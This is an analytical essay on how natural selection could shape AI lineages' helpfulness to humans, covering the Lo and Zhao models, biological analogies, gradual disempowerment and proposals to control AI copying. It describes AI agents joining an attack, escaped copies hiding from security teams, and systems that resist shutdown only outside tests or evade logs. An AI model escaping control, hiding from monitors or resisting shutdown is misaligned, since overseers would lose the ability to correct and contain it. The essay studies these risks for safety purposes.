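In the simplest case, people make no mistakes and the lineage cannot restore itself. Only the instances that helped come back after a failure, so a failure multiplies the lineage's size by f × H. A normal cycle multiplies it by m × (1 − c × f). The long-run growth rate per cycle is the average logarithm of these factors:

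p × ln(f × H) + (1 − p) × ln(m × (1 − c × f))

A slightly larger f raises the first term at a rate of p/f and lowers the second at a rate of (1 − p) × c / (1 − c × f). Growth is fastest where the two rates are equal, which gives

p × (1 − c × f) = (1 − p) × c × f

and therefore

f = p/c

If p is larger than c, the best share is 1. The copying rate m and the amount of human restoration H don't affect the best share, because they multiply the size of every such lineage by the same factor.

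Suppose a failure happens in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. The best aligned share is then 0.02/0.10, or 20%. The table uses m = 1.5 and H = 1.

| Aligned share | Average copies per instance and cycle | Long-run growth rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.47 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 5% | 1.46 | 0.333 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 0.345 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 0.333 |
| 100% | 1.34 | 0.294 |

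Helping works like insurance. The lineage gives up some copies in normal cycles so that people will restore part of it after a failure. When failures are rare compared with the loss from helping, it is best to insure only a small part of the lineage. In the nesting example, by contrast, an animal that chooses the wrong place loses all its offspring, which corresponds to a c of almost 1, so the best share equals the probability itself.

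Most people would not call a lineage aligned if only 20% of its instances are, since the other 80% do nothing for humans. That share is also the most that restoration alone can produce, because human mistakes and self-restoration can only lower it.

### Leakage and substitution

With imperfect targeting and some self-restoration, the aligned share that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s) / (2s − 1) − (1 − p) × (h/H) / (2s − 1)

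Selection favours no help if the result is negative, and help from every instance if it exceeds 1. The formula applies when s is above 0.5.

The first term, p/c, is the *hedge*, the value of helping as insurance. The second, *leakage*, is subtracted because people mistakenly restore some instances that did not help, and so gave up nothing. The third, *substitution*, is subtracted because a lineage that can restore itself has less need of the restoration it earns by helping. Both deductions contain 2s − 1, the difference between a helpful and an unhelpful instance's chances of restoration. When that difference is small, helping adds little protection, so the deductions are larger.

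In the same example, suppose targeting is 95% accurate and the lineage can restore 5% as many instances as people can. Leakage and substitution each reduce the aligned share by about 5.4 percentage points, leaving it at about 9%.

| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share without self-restoration | Self-restoration at which helping disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% of human restoration |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
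| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85.5% or less | 0% | None needed |

Selection could therefore stop favouring help before an AI lineage became self-sufficient. If people could restore five times as many instances as the lineage could by itself, the lineage would still depend heavily on them, but selection would favour almost no help even with perfect targeting. Targeting also has to be very accurate. If helpful and unhelpful instances are equally common, 85% accuracy still restores about one unhelpful instance for every six helpful ones.

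### Rewards in normal times

People can also give useful AI systems money, data or computing power without waiting for a failure. In Lo and Zhao's model, a reward lets an instance make B × m extra copies in a normal cycle. People reward a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. On average, helping therefore earns (2s − 1) × B and costs c, both as fractions of the m copies that an unrewarded, unhelpful instance leaves. Selection favours help from every instance if

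(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

Helping then doesn't reduce an instance's copying overall in normal cycles, and it brings extra protection after a failure. If helping lowers copying by 10% and people target rewards with 90% accuracy, a reward that raises an instance's copying by 12.5% is enough. At 60% accuracy, the reward would have to raise it by 50%, and if people chose at random, no reward would be large enough.

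Rewards that don't cover the whole cost still make the insurance cheaper. With rewards, the hedge term becomes

p × [1 + (1 − s) × B] / [c − (2s − 1) × B]

while leakage and substitution stay the same. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a reward that covers half the cost in the example doubles the aligned share to 40%. One that covers 80% of the cost raises it to 100%.

Lo and Zhao compare the condition for full alignment with Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping spreads if

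relatedness × benefit > cost

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1, so the gene spreads. In the AI model, 2s − 1 takes the place of relatedness. Both numbers measure how reliably a benefit reaches carriers of the helpful trait rather than non-carriers.

In Hamilton's rule, however, the benefit is what the recipient gains from the help, whereas B in the AI condition is what people give back. The AI condition therefore doesn't include the value of the help to people. A system that found a cure for a disease would gain no copies unless somebody rewarded it, and a system that only flattered its users might gain many. In the model, failing to reward real help or rewarding flattery lowers the targeting accuracy.

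Rewards describe today's commercial AI better than insurance does, because customers pay for useful work every day. When rewards offset what a lineage loses by helping, selection favours helping as long as people control resources that the lineage can use to make more copies. This holds even if the lineage can restore itself perfectly after a failure.

### Plants that punish unhelpful bacteria

Soybeans, peas and other legumes face a similar free-rider problem. Bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules, small swellings on a legume's roots, where they convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The bacteria use energy to do this, and the plant feeds them in return. A plant usually hosts several strains, so a strain that converted no nitrogen could live on food that the plant produced with the other strains' help.

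Biologists tested how soybeans respond to bacteria that supply little nitrogen. They replaced the air around the nodules of whole plants, half of a plant's root system or single nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen. The bacteria there could fix only about 1% of the normal amount of nitrogen, although they were the same strain as the bacteria in ordinary air. Their reproductive success fell by about half, even though the energy they saved should have let them multiply faster if the plants had not responded. Within 48 hours their nodules also let in less oxygen, which suggests that the plant limited their reproduction by restricting their oxygen supply.

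The bacteria that fixed nitrogen used resources to do so and still reproduced about twice as well as those that didn't. The plant's support therefore more than made up for the resources used, as the condition for full alignment requires. Kiers (2006) found that the plant's response varies by degree. Among bacteria that fixed about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of their potential, those that fixed more tended to leave more descendants. The penalty for fixing little was more severe in plants that also received nitrate, another source of nitrogen.

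A plant's standard can also depend on what other bacteria offer. In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) grew peas with their roots split into two parts and found that the plants compare nodules across the whole root system. People do something similar when they switch to a better AI model. Relative standards can keep raising the level of service, but the best available system may still not be good.

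Plants target their sanctions less precisely when different bacteria share a nodule. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* reports that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells. In *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating*, researchers gave plants a mixture of normal bacteria and mutants that could not fix nitrogen. About 40% of the nodules contained both, and inside these the mutants had an advantage. Similarly, if people restored a whole data centre because some of its AI instances had been useful, the unhelpful instances would benefit too.

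Strains that fix little or no nitrogen are still common in some soils. Bacteria also evolve much faster than their hosts. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* points out that bacteria can divide within hours while a plant generation takes months or years, so cheating is more likely to arise among them. Lo and Zhao assume 25 to 120 AI cycles in one human generation, but people, unlike plants, can change how they choose without evolving.

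These experiments support the argument about rewards more than the argument about insurance, because the plants feed helpful bacteria continuously, whereas people in Lo and Zhao's insurance mechanism act only after a rare disaster.

### Parasites that depend on their host's offspring

A lineage can also evolve to treat its host well without anyone checking its behaviour. A parasite that spreads only from its host to the host's offspring (vertical transmission) leaves fewer descendants if it makes the host too ill to reproduce. A parasite that spreads between unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission) can harm one host and move on to the next.

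Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, tested this with f1, a virus that weakens bacteria without killing them. They alternated periods in which the virus could pass only to the descendants of infected bacteria with periods in which it had to infect new bacteria. The first kind of period was eight times as long in one treatment as in the other. Viruses that had to infect new bacteria more often evolved to multiply faster and do more harm.

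*Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports an experiment in which vertical transmission also made the virus milder. The host plants became more resistant at the same time, so the improvement did not come from the virus alone. Results were less clear for M13, another virus that infects bacteria. According to *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, infected bacteria grew significantly faster than their infected ancestor only in the treatment where horizontal transmission was rare.

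*Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* shows theoretically that vertical transmission can favour more harmful parasites when hosts evolve too. *Virulence and Vertically Transmitted Pathogens* explains that such models give different results partly because some assume that immune defences reduce a host's fitness all the time, while others assume they do so only during infection. If only infected hosts lose fitness this way, vertical transmission can make a parasite more harmful even if the host population would stop growing on its own, without the parasite.

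An AI lineage that could gain copies only when its own users prospered would resemble a vertically transmitted parasite. A company's private model, for instance, might spread only as the company grew. Serving the company well would then help that lineage more than its competitors, so free riders would no longer share the gain. But the model could still harm everyone outside the company. Lo and Zhao treat people as a single population that every AI lineage shares, so their main results don't include this route to helpfulness.

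Few AI models are tied so closely to one user. A commercial model that loses one customer can serve another, and an open-weight model can run for anyone. Purely vertical transmission is rare even among parasites. A parasite that spreads only through its hosts' offspring risks extinction, according to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, and nearly all parasites that use this route can also infect new hosts.

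### When all instances act together

The insurance argument depends on the instances of a lineage choosing independently, so that a fifth of them can help while the others copy themselves. But copies of one model often behave alike in the same situation, so Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage make one shared choice each cycle. Mixing the two choices then no longer protects part of the lineage, and selection favours either helping in every cycle or never helping, depending on the numbers.

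In the example with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, failures are separated by an average of 49 normal cycles. A lineage that always helps makes 10% fewer copies in each normal cycle than one that never helps. If the two start at the same size, after 49 normal cycles the helpful lineage is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 1/175, the size of the other. Helping is better only if a failure reduces the unhelpful lineage at least about 175 times as much as the helpful one.

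If instances don't restore themselves, selection favours helping only when people restore helpful instances at least 175 times as often as unhelpful ones, a targeting accuracy of about 99.4%. If targeting is perfect, selection favours helping only when self-restoration is below about 0.6% of human restoration. When instances act independently, targeting accuracy must be at least 85.5% in the first case, and self-restoration must be below 20% of human restoration in the second.

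| | Independent instances | All instances act together |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned share under perfect targeting, without self-restoration | 20% | 100% |
| Accuracy needed without self-restoration | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| Highest self-restoration under perfect targeting | 20% of human restoration | 0.6% |

More frequent failures would make the requirement much easier to meet. If one cycle in ten had a failure, 72% accuracy would be enough for a coordinated lineage without self-restoration.

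Real AI systems probably fall between these extremes. Brennan and colleagues note that some agents in the Hugging Face incident showed restraint while others joined the attack, so the agents evidently did not all act as one. They did not act independently either, since a much larger proportion joined after one of them shared a way to get data.

### Restoring instances or whole models

The insurance mechanism also requires people to restore some instances of a lineage and not others. They can do this when each instance has its own records and server, but it is much harder when the fault is in the shared weights, because repairing them fixes it for every instance. Later in their paper, Lo and Zhao themselves assume that a software patch serves all instances that depend on it.

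People would then have to decide whether to repair the whole model. If they based this on how many of its instances had helped them, selection would favour helping just enough to make the model worth repairing. If they based it on whether the model earned money, selection would favour earning money, even in ways that harmed people who were not customers. A developer with a profitable model has a reason to bring back all of its instances, and the helpful ones would then gain no advantage over the others.

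Another difficulty is that failures are rare. With cycles of three months to a year, the range Lo and Zhao use, a failure probability of 2% per cycle means one failure every 12 to 50 years on average. In the 50 cycles before a typical failure, a lineage that never helps grows to 2.7 times the size of one that starts out equal but has an aligned share of 20%. The insurance therefore matters only if a lineage lasts until a failure. A single model rarely does, though a family of models that inherits the same behaviour might.

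In the simplest case, the first failure removes lineages that never help, but selection among the remaining ones is slow. In the example, a lineage with an aligned share of 20% has a growth rate only 0.012 per cycle higher than one with a share of 50%. If the faster-growing lineage starts with one instance for every thousand of the other's, it takes about 570 cycles on average to catch up, which is more than 140 years even if each cycle lasts three months.

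Nobody has measured how often such failures occur or how accurately people would respond to them. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of illustrative values, with failures in 0.1% to 5% of cycles, costs of 2% to 50%, and no rewards or self-restoration. Selection favoured some help in only 7.9% of the combinations. When they assumed much more accurate targeting, the figure rose to 48.5%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and don't measure how likely real AI systems are to help people. They do show how much the insurance depends on people knowing which systems helped them.

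## How dependence can wear away, and what then happens to humans

Under the insurance mechanism, helping people benefits an AI lineage only while the lineage needs people to restore it and people can tell which instances helped. Lo and Zhao analyse three ways these conditions could weaken: AI lineages become good at repairing themselves, they become too numerous for people to restore, or people stop checking who helped. In all three cases, Lo and Zhao assume that people give no rewards in normal times. Well-targeted rewards that offset the disadvantage of helping would make the first two changes harmless. They would not solve the third, because people can't target rewards without checking behaviour.

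### Investing in self-repair

A lineage can also insure itself with backups, spare servers and repair software of its own. Suppose its instances inherit a habit of spending a fraction i of their resources on these, and each instance then leaves ζ × i copies after a shared failure without human help. The number ζ measures how much protection the spending buys. Selection favours self-repair over helping people if

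ζ > (2s − 1) × H / c

where s is again the targeting accuracy, H is human restoration and c is the fraction of resources that helping uses. The right side is the extra restoration that helping earns per unit of resources. With 95% accuracy, H = 1 and c = 0.10, it equals 9. If the lineage spends another 1% of its resources on helping people, it has 9 more copies after a failure for every 100 instances. Self-repair is the better choice if the same 1% brings more than 9.

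The fastest-growing lineage switches abruptly from helping people to repairing itself when ζ passes 9. If failures happen in 2% of cycles and ζ is 8.9, it has an aligned share of 15%, which uses 1.5% of its resources. If ζ is 9.1, it puts the same 1.5% into self-repair and nothing into helping people. The two kinds of protection are interchangeable in the model, so a lineage does best to put everything into whichever gives more protection for the same resources. More accurate targeting raises the threshold, but only to 10 even when targeting is perfect.

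The population would change much more slowly. At ζ = 10, the best self-repairing lineage grows only about 0.0016 per cycle faster than the best helpful one. If it started with one instance for every thousand of the helpful lineage's, it would need about 4,400 cycles to catch up, or over a thousand years at three months per cycle. At ζ = 90, it would need about 170 cycles, or 42 years. Engineers could make the same change in a single release if they noticed that backups worked better than goodwill.

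The abruptness also depends on assuming that each further unit of spending buys as much protection as the first. A few backups in separate places cost far less than replacing a destroyed data centre. If a lineage could restore 5% as many instances as people could for almost nothing, but no more than that however much it spent, its best aligned share would fall from 15% to 9% instead of to zero.

### Too many instances to restore

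Helping can also stop paying when self-repair gets no better. Lo and Zhao suppose that people have a fixed total capacity K for restoration, so that each instance they choose to restore leaves K/N copies when the AI population has N instances. As N grows, human help per instance shrinks while each instance's capacity for self-restoration, h, stays the same. Selection stops favouring help once

h × N / K ≥ h_max

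where h_max is the ratio of self-restoration to human restoration at which helping disappears. In the example with 95% accuracy, that ratio is about 13%.

Suppose K is 10,000 and a lineage can restore one instance in a hundred by itself.

| AI instances | Human restoration per chosen instance | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 13.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.20 | 9.1% |
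| 100,000 | 0.10 | 3.7% |
| 134,000 or more | 0.075 or less | 0% |

Whether the loss of helping is permanent depends on the growth floor, a lineage's long-run growth rate without human help. If the floor is positive, the loss is permanent, because the AI population keeps growing and eventually stays above the size at which helping ends. In Lo and Zhao's simulation with a negative growth floor, helping disappeared during long periods without failures but returned each time failures had cut the population back. A lineage that could not restore itself would keep helping, because human repair, even if unlikely, would be its only chance of recovery.

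A growing AI population could plausibly dilute human help when repair means replacing hardware or sending engineers, since both take time and money for each machine. Dilution is less plausible for a fault in shared software, where one patch can repair any number of instances. People might also train more engineers as AI becomes more valuable to them. If human capacity for repairs grew as fast as the AI population, help per instance would not fall.

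### When people stop checking

Checking what AI systems do takes time and money, and people who don't check can still benefit when others do. To model this, Lo and Zhao divide humans into judges, who restore helpful instances more often than unhelpful ones, and others, who restore instances at random. Children inherit their parents' type.

If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, judges pay for checking and gain nothing extra, so their share of the population falls towards zero. This is a second free-rider problem, among people rather than among AI lineages. Judges can become more common only if some of the benefit goes to them alone:

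private share × E × f × benefit > cost of judging

Exposure, E, measures how strongly AI affects people, and it increases with the number of AI instances per person. The benefit is how much helpful AI activity adds to human population growth per unit of exposure. The aligned share is f, and the private share is the fraction of the benefit that only judges receive.

The aligned share depends on how many people judge. In the example with failures in 2% of cycles and a 10% cost of helping, selection favours help only if targeting is more than 85.5% accurate. If judges never made mistakes and everyone else chose at random, more than 71% of people would have to judge to reach that accuracy. Below that level, judges have no helpful behaviour to reward, so they gain nothing from judging.

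Judging therefore needs a critical mass. Suppose the private benefit adds 0.10 × f to judges' growth rate per generation, where f is the aligned share, and judging lowers that rate by 0.01. The two effects balance when f is 10%, which requires 83% of people to judge. With fewer judges, judging dies out, and with more it spreads to everyone. If exposure doubles, the critical mass falls to 77%. If 80% of people judge, judging could therefore die out or spread, depending on whether exposure rises before too many people stop judging.

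The free-rider problem is real, but inheritance is an odd way to model it. People stop reading safety reports within a year rather than over generations, and they can start again just as fast. Institutions can also do what individuals acting alone would not. For example, few people test their own drinking water, because they pay taxes for somebody else to do it. A company that tests several models before buying one keeps much of the benefit, though it has less reason to test for harm to outsiders. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

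### How much help people need

Even if selection favours some help, it may be too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao describe the effect of AI on people through the growth rate of the human population per generation:

human growth = g + E × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm]

Here g is the growth rate without AI, and "harm" is how much AI activity that does not help people subtracts from their growth per unit of exposure. If exposure can rise no higher than E_max, human growth stays positive at every level of exposure only if the aligned share exceeds

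required share = (harm − g / E_max) / (benefit + harm)

If exposure has no upper limit, the term g / E_max disappears, and the required share is one half when benefit and harm are equal.

With g = 0.1, a benefit of 1, a harm of 0.5 and a maximum exposure of 1, people need an aligned share of 27%. If selection favours only 9%, as in the earlier example with a little self-restoration, the human population still grows while AI is rare. It starts to shrink once exposure passes about 0.27, and at full exposure it loses 23% per generation. Early human growth would therefore be no evidence that the aligned share was high enough.

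The requirements for survival are stricter than those for any help at all. The table again uses failures in 2% of cycles, a 10% cost and no rewards.

| Aligned share to exceed | Targeting accuracy needed without self-restoration | Limit on self-restoration under perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.5% | 20% of human restoration |
| 10% | 91.5% | 10% |
| 15% | 95.4% | 5% |
| 20% or more | Impossible | Impossible |

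In the model, if the aligned share stays below the required level and the AI population can outgrow the human population without any human help, the human population eventually declines towards zero. Dilution and the disappearance of judges both lead to this outcome, because each reduces the aligned share to zero. These results apply only to AI that can already manage without humans, which current systems cannot do for long.

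Lo and Zhao also tested this stricter condition on their 400,000 combinations of illustrative values, with required shares between 10% and 90%. Selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of the combinations, compared with 7.9% for any help. The 2.4% rose to 11.9% when failures were more frequent and to 20.1% when helping was less of a burden. It rose to 36.4% when a reward for helping let an instance make 20% more copies in normal cycles, with the original ranges for everything else. This regular reward therefore had a larger effect than improving any single condition that makes helping useful as insurance against failures.

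### AI that cannot recover alone

An AI population that cannot restore itself declines when people do, so in the model it cannot drive the human population to zero. People can still do badly, however. In one simulation, failures struck in 10% of cycles, helping carried a 20% penalty and targeting was 80% accurate. Selection favoured an aligned share of 20%, but people needed 32%. As AI spread, the human population shrank until the AI population collapsed for lack of restoration. The human population then recovered, followed by the AI population.

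This resembles predator-prey cycles, but it is weaker protection than it sounds. In the model, population size is a continuous quantity that can fall to any small fraction and recover. A real human population might have a threshold like that of the seabird colony, below which too few people remain to run hospitals, farms or power stations. The protection also works only through failures, so if none happens for decades, the AI population can keep growing and doing harm.

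### AI that can recover alone

If AI can restore itself and grow without people, the human and AI populations can each cause the other to grow or shrink. Lo and Zhao assume that a larger human population can restore more instances. Human growth therefore makes helping more valuable to AI lineages, and more help leads to more human growth. Human decline reduces restoration, which reduces help and speeds up the decline. In the model, once the aligned share exceeds the required level, it never falls back below that level.

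Before that point, people are in a race against the spread of AI. Because AI is still too rare to do them much harm, their numbers grow and the aligned share rises. In the simulation, a lineage could restore half of its instances on its own, targeting was 98% accurate, and failures and costs were the same as in the previous simulation. People again needed an aligned share of 32%. Under these assumptions, selection favours that much help only once people can restore almost six times as many instances as the lineage can on its own.

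Two runs began from the same starting point, with the same settings, and differed only in when failures happened. In the first, five failures during the first human generation slowed the spread of AI. The aligned share passed 32% in the fourth generation, and from then on the human population grew without limit. In the second, the first generation had only one failure, so AI spread faster. The human population began to shrink before the aligned share was high enough, and selection eventually favoured AI that gave humans no help. People won the race within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs from this starting point.

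That figure depends on the starting point and settings Lo and Zhao chose, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances. But the simulation does show that chance could decide the outcome early on, and that failures which set AI back can give people time. The race in the model is also slow, since ten generations take 250 to 300 years.

### Births, speed and missing measurements

The conclusions about human survival depend most on the assumption that AI which doesn't help people lowers their population growth. Lo and Zhao build this into the equation without explaining how it would happen. One possible mechanism is the competition for land and energy in Korinek's model, though people who own those resources would gain from it. If the harm is small enough, the required share is zero or negative, and people survive alongside AI that never helps. In the example above, which sets the harm at 0.5,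 this would happen if the harm were 0.1 or less.

The equation also assumes that the human population would grow forever without AI. The United Nations expects it to peak later this century, for reasons unrelated to AI. If g were negative, people would need help from AI just to keep their numbers steady. Population size is also a poor measure of how well people live. Lo and Zhao use "coexistence" for an outcome in which both populations grow without limit, but cattle numbers have also grown under human control.

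The second weakness is that the race assumes every AI instance immediately has the aligned share that is best for its lineage's growth, however conditions change. An appendix to the same paper suggests that selection would take far longer to produce this adjustment. Lo and Zhao started with AI populations in which human rewards and penalties had made most instances helpful, then removed those incentives. With 50 AI cycles per human generation, the average aligned share took a median of 12 to 45 human generations, depending on the settings, to come within five percentage points of its final level. Even the shortest of these medians is longer than the ten generations in which the race was supposed to be decided.

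Slow adjustment could mislead people as well as protect them. The average aligned share stayed at 87% or more throughout the first generation, even though in one case it was falling towards 20%, below the 33% that people needed. Anyone who measured AI behaviour during that generation would have seen a very helpful population. Deliberate redesign could be much faster than selection, but designers might not aim for the share that makes a lineage grow fastest.

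Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these equations, including the failure rate, the targeting accuracy, and the effect of an extra AI instance on human births. Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

### A model of mutual benefit without competition

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also describes people and AI as partners that can benefit each other, but leaves out competition between AI lineages. Every person and every AI agent has three variables: resources, trust and social legitimacy. Each AI agent also has a fourth, its freedom to develop. The whole system moves towards higher values of a single score:

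J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

S stands for safety, U for mutual benefit, R for reversibility, D for AI's freedom to develop and C for conflict, and the Greek letters are weights. With x for the full list of variables, this leads to

dx/dt = b − A × x − ν × x³

where b is support from outside the system and the last term stops runaway growth. The matrix A adds up everything that holds the variables back and subtracts mutual benefit:

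A = Q + γG + λK − δM

Here Q stands for self-limitation, G for governance, K for conflict and M for mutual benefit. Chakraborty proves that the system always settles at the same point, wherever it starts, if

smallest eigenvalue of (Q + γG + λK) > δ × largest eigenvalue of M

The weakest restraint must outweigh the strongest mutual reinforcement. Otherwise, the system may have several resting points, and where it starts can determine which one it reaches.

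A single stable resting point isn't necessarily good. If outside support b is zero and the condition holds, the only resting point is x = 0, where no one has any resources, trust or legitimacy. Weakening mutual benefit also makes the condition easier to meet. The theorem is about stability, and whether people do well depends on numbers it doesn't specify.

The model also has no mechanism for dependence to wear away. Chakraborty scores each pair of a person and an AI agent by how well each one's supplies match the other's needs. Suppose a person wants only information and the AI supplies information and physical work in equal amounts, a match of 0.71. If the AI needs only electricity and the person supplies only electricity, the match in the other direction is 1, and the pair scores the average, about 0.85. If the AI later needed nothing from people, the score would drop to about 0.35, but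 someone would have to enter that change by hand. The score also compares the mix of goods and ignores total amounts, so the pair would still score about 0.85 if the AI cut its need for human electricity by 99%.

In Lo and Zhao's model, mutual benefit has to be explained, and a lineage that takes without giving can displace one that gives. No such lineage can arise when the whole system is optimized to raise a shared score.

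Chakraborty also simulated a simpler system with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. From a grid of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit for either side. The similarity to Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence, because Chakraborty varied the starting point in a system without randomness, while Lo and Zhao varied the failures from a fixed starting point. Chakraborty's paper does not give the equations of the four-variable system, so readers cannot check how much the result depends on them.

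### Institutions that need people less

People could also lose influence without any decline in their numbers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. The paper suggests that this need for human work, though less visible than voting or consumer choice, may be a more important source of influence. If AI replaces that work, institutions could drift away from what people want even if no AI system seeks power.

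People are both the main workers and the main customers. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage over its rivals, but if all companies do this, wages no longer give people much influence over what the economy produces. Schools and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people easier to replace.

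States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed governments to become more responsive. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to grant rights. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and policed its territory with machines would have less reason to do either.

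The argument about culture is similar to the one about parasites. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, so its dependence on human hosts limits the damage it can do. If AI systems could also create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea could survive even if it ruined every human community that adopted it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people control a shrinking part of the economy, though investments or state payments may make them richer than today. In the absolute form, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Losses of influence in different areas can reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from automation can pay for political influence and use it to block laws that would protect human workers.

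This mechanism largely avoids the free-rider problem in Butler's argument. A state that educates its own workers keeps much of the gain, because they mostly work and pay taxes there. In this respect, the state is more like a parasite that can spread only through its host's offspring. Replacing those workers with AI removes the state's gain from educating them, even if nobody becomes more hostile to them.

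Still, history only partly supports this. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally, so needing people's labour does not guarantee treating them decently. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge such abuses, and claim only that societies which fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and many of them are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while they still have bargaining power may outlast the dependence that produced them, though no state has yet been able to do without its people's work altogether.

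The pace of the decline is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Yet the economies and states that would be weakening also build the chips, power stations and data centres that this progress needs. AI development would stall if they broke down before machines could replace them, but it would not stall for this reason if they kept working smoothly while people lost their say in them.

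## Keeping AI reproduction under human influence

People still decide which AI models most data centres run. While that lasts, they can restrict copying, penalise systems that behave badly, or try to ensure that an AI lineage spreads only when people also spread. Each measure changes which variants leave the most copies, and some could favour variants that nobody wanted.

### Central control of copying

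Müller and colleagues want humans to keep central control of AI reproduction. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this control must be "absolute and complete". Boudry disagrees with them about how close the danger is, but he too writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

*Robot Evolution* proposes keeping evolving robots under human control by letting them reproduce only in one or a few centres, where 3D printers and automated assembly lines make their offspring. The centre can count the robots, limit how many it makes per day and test new ones before releasing them. A kill switch can stop all reproduction. This suits robots because they have no factory outside the centre, but it would be harder to apply to AI models, which need only another suitable computer to reproduce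 outside their developer's data centre.

Müller and colleagues insist on complete control because they expect anything less to select most strongly for the ability to escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They are right about the direction of selection, but incomplete control can still make a lasting escape much less likely by reducing the number of copies in which that ability could arise. In the earlier leakage example, escaped copies each make 0.15 copies per month, and the 1,200 that escape over ten years eventually leave about 3,600 descendants. If one descendant in a thousand has altered code that hides it from security teams, three or four hidden copies arise on average. If the teams triple the loss rate to 0.60, hiding becomes a much bigger advantage, but there are only about 400 descendants, and the average number of hidden copies falls to 0.4.

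Once a model's weights are released for anyone to download, copying can no longer be controlled centrally. Governments could tell hosting sites to delete the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, but private copies would remain. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which officials could monitor, but small models don't, and Zhou and Freeman expect that some of them will soon be able to spread across household devices. Taken literally, complete control would require an end to open releases, and even that wouldn't control the models already in circulation.

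A ban on open releases would also do some harm. Independent researchers use open weights to study how models work, and a ban would leave all decisions about copying to a few companies or governments. They would select for whatever they wanted, so their control would protect the public only if they were accountable to it.

Müller and colleagues also propose treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception becomes a disadvantage. Rana and Singh suggest how regulators could put this into practice. Regulators would check whether an AI system, together with its tools, can start new instances, pass on changes to its instructions, memories or code, and produce new variants. They would also check what selection pressures it faces and which outside computers or institutions it can reach. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records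 of everything that copies can inherit and meet fixed conditions before a release. The table lists four of these conditions, with a guess at what each might favour if developers applied it imperfectly.

| Condition for release | Systems that would leave fewer copies | Systems that could still spread |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot obtain cloud computing on its own | Those that rent servers | Those that get a person to rent servers for them |
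| Every variant has a signature that the developer can revoke | Unsigned variants on computers that check signatures | Variants that reach computers that do not check |
| An independent log records risky actions | Those whose harmful actions appear in the log | Those that get the same result through unrecorded actions |
| The system passes planned shutdown tests | Those that resist shutdown in a test | Those that resist only outside tests |

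Lineage records have fewer side effects, since keeping a record does not by itself help or hinder any variant. If copies turned up outside a company, the records could help investigators find out whether they came from a continuing leak or a self-sustaining population.

Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, defend early action with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration. It holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that society should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That rule could justify almost any restriction, because some expert will usually expect a catastrophe. The Rio principle is enough to justify cheap measures such as lineage records. Anyone proposing to ban open weights would have to weigh the danger averted against what people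 would lose.

### Rules that name self-replication

Several nonbinding international statements have addressed AI self-replication since 2024. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared in Seoul that AI able to replicate and adapt without human permission could pose severe risks. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and gives self-replication as an example of what they could prohibit.

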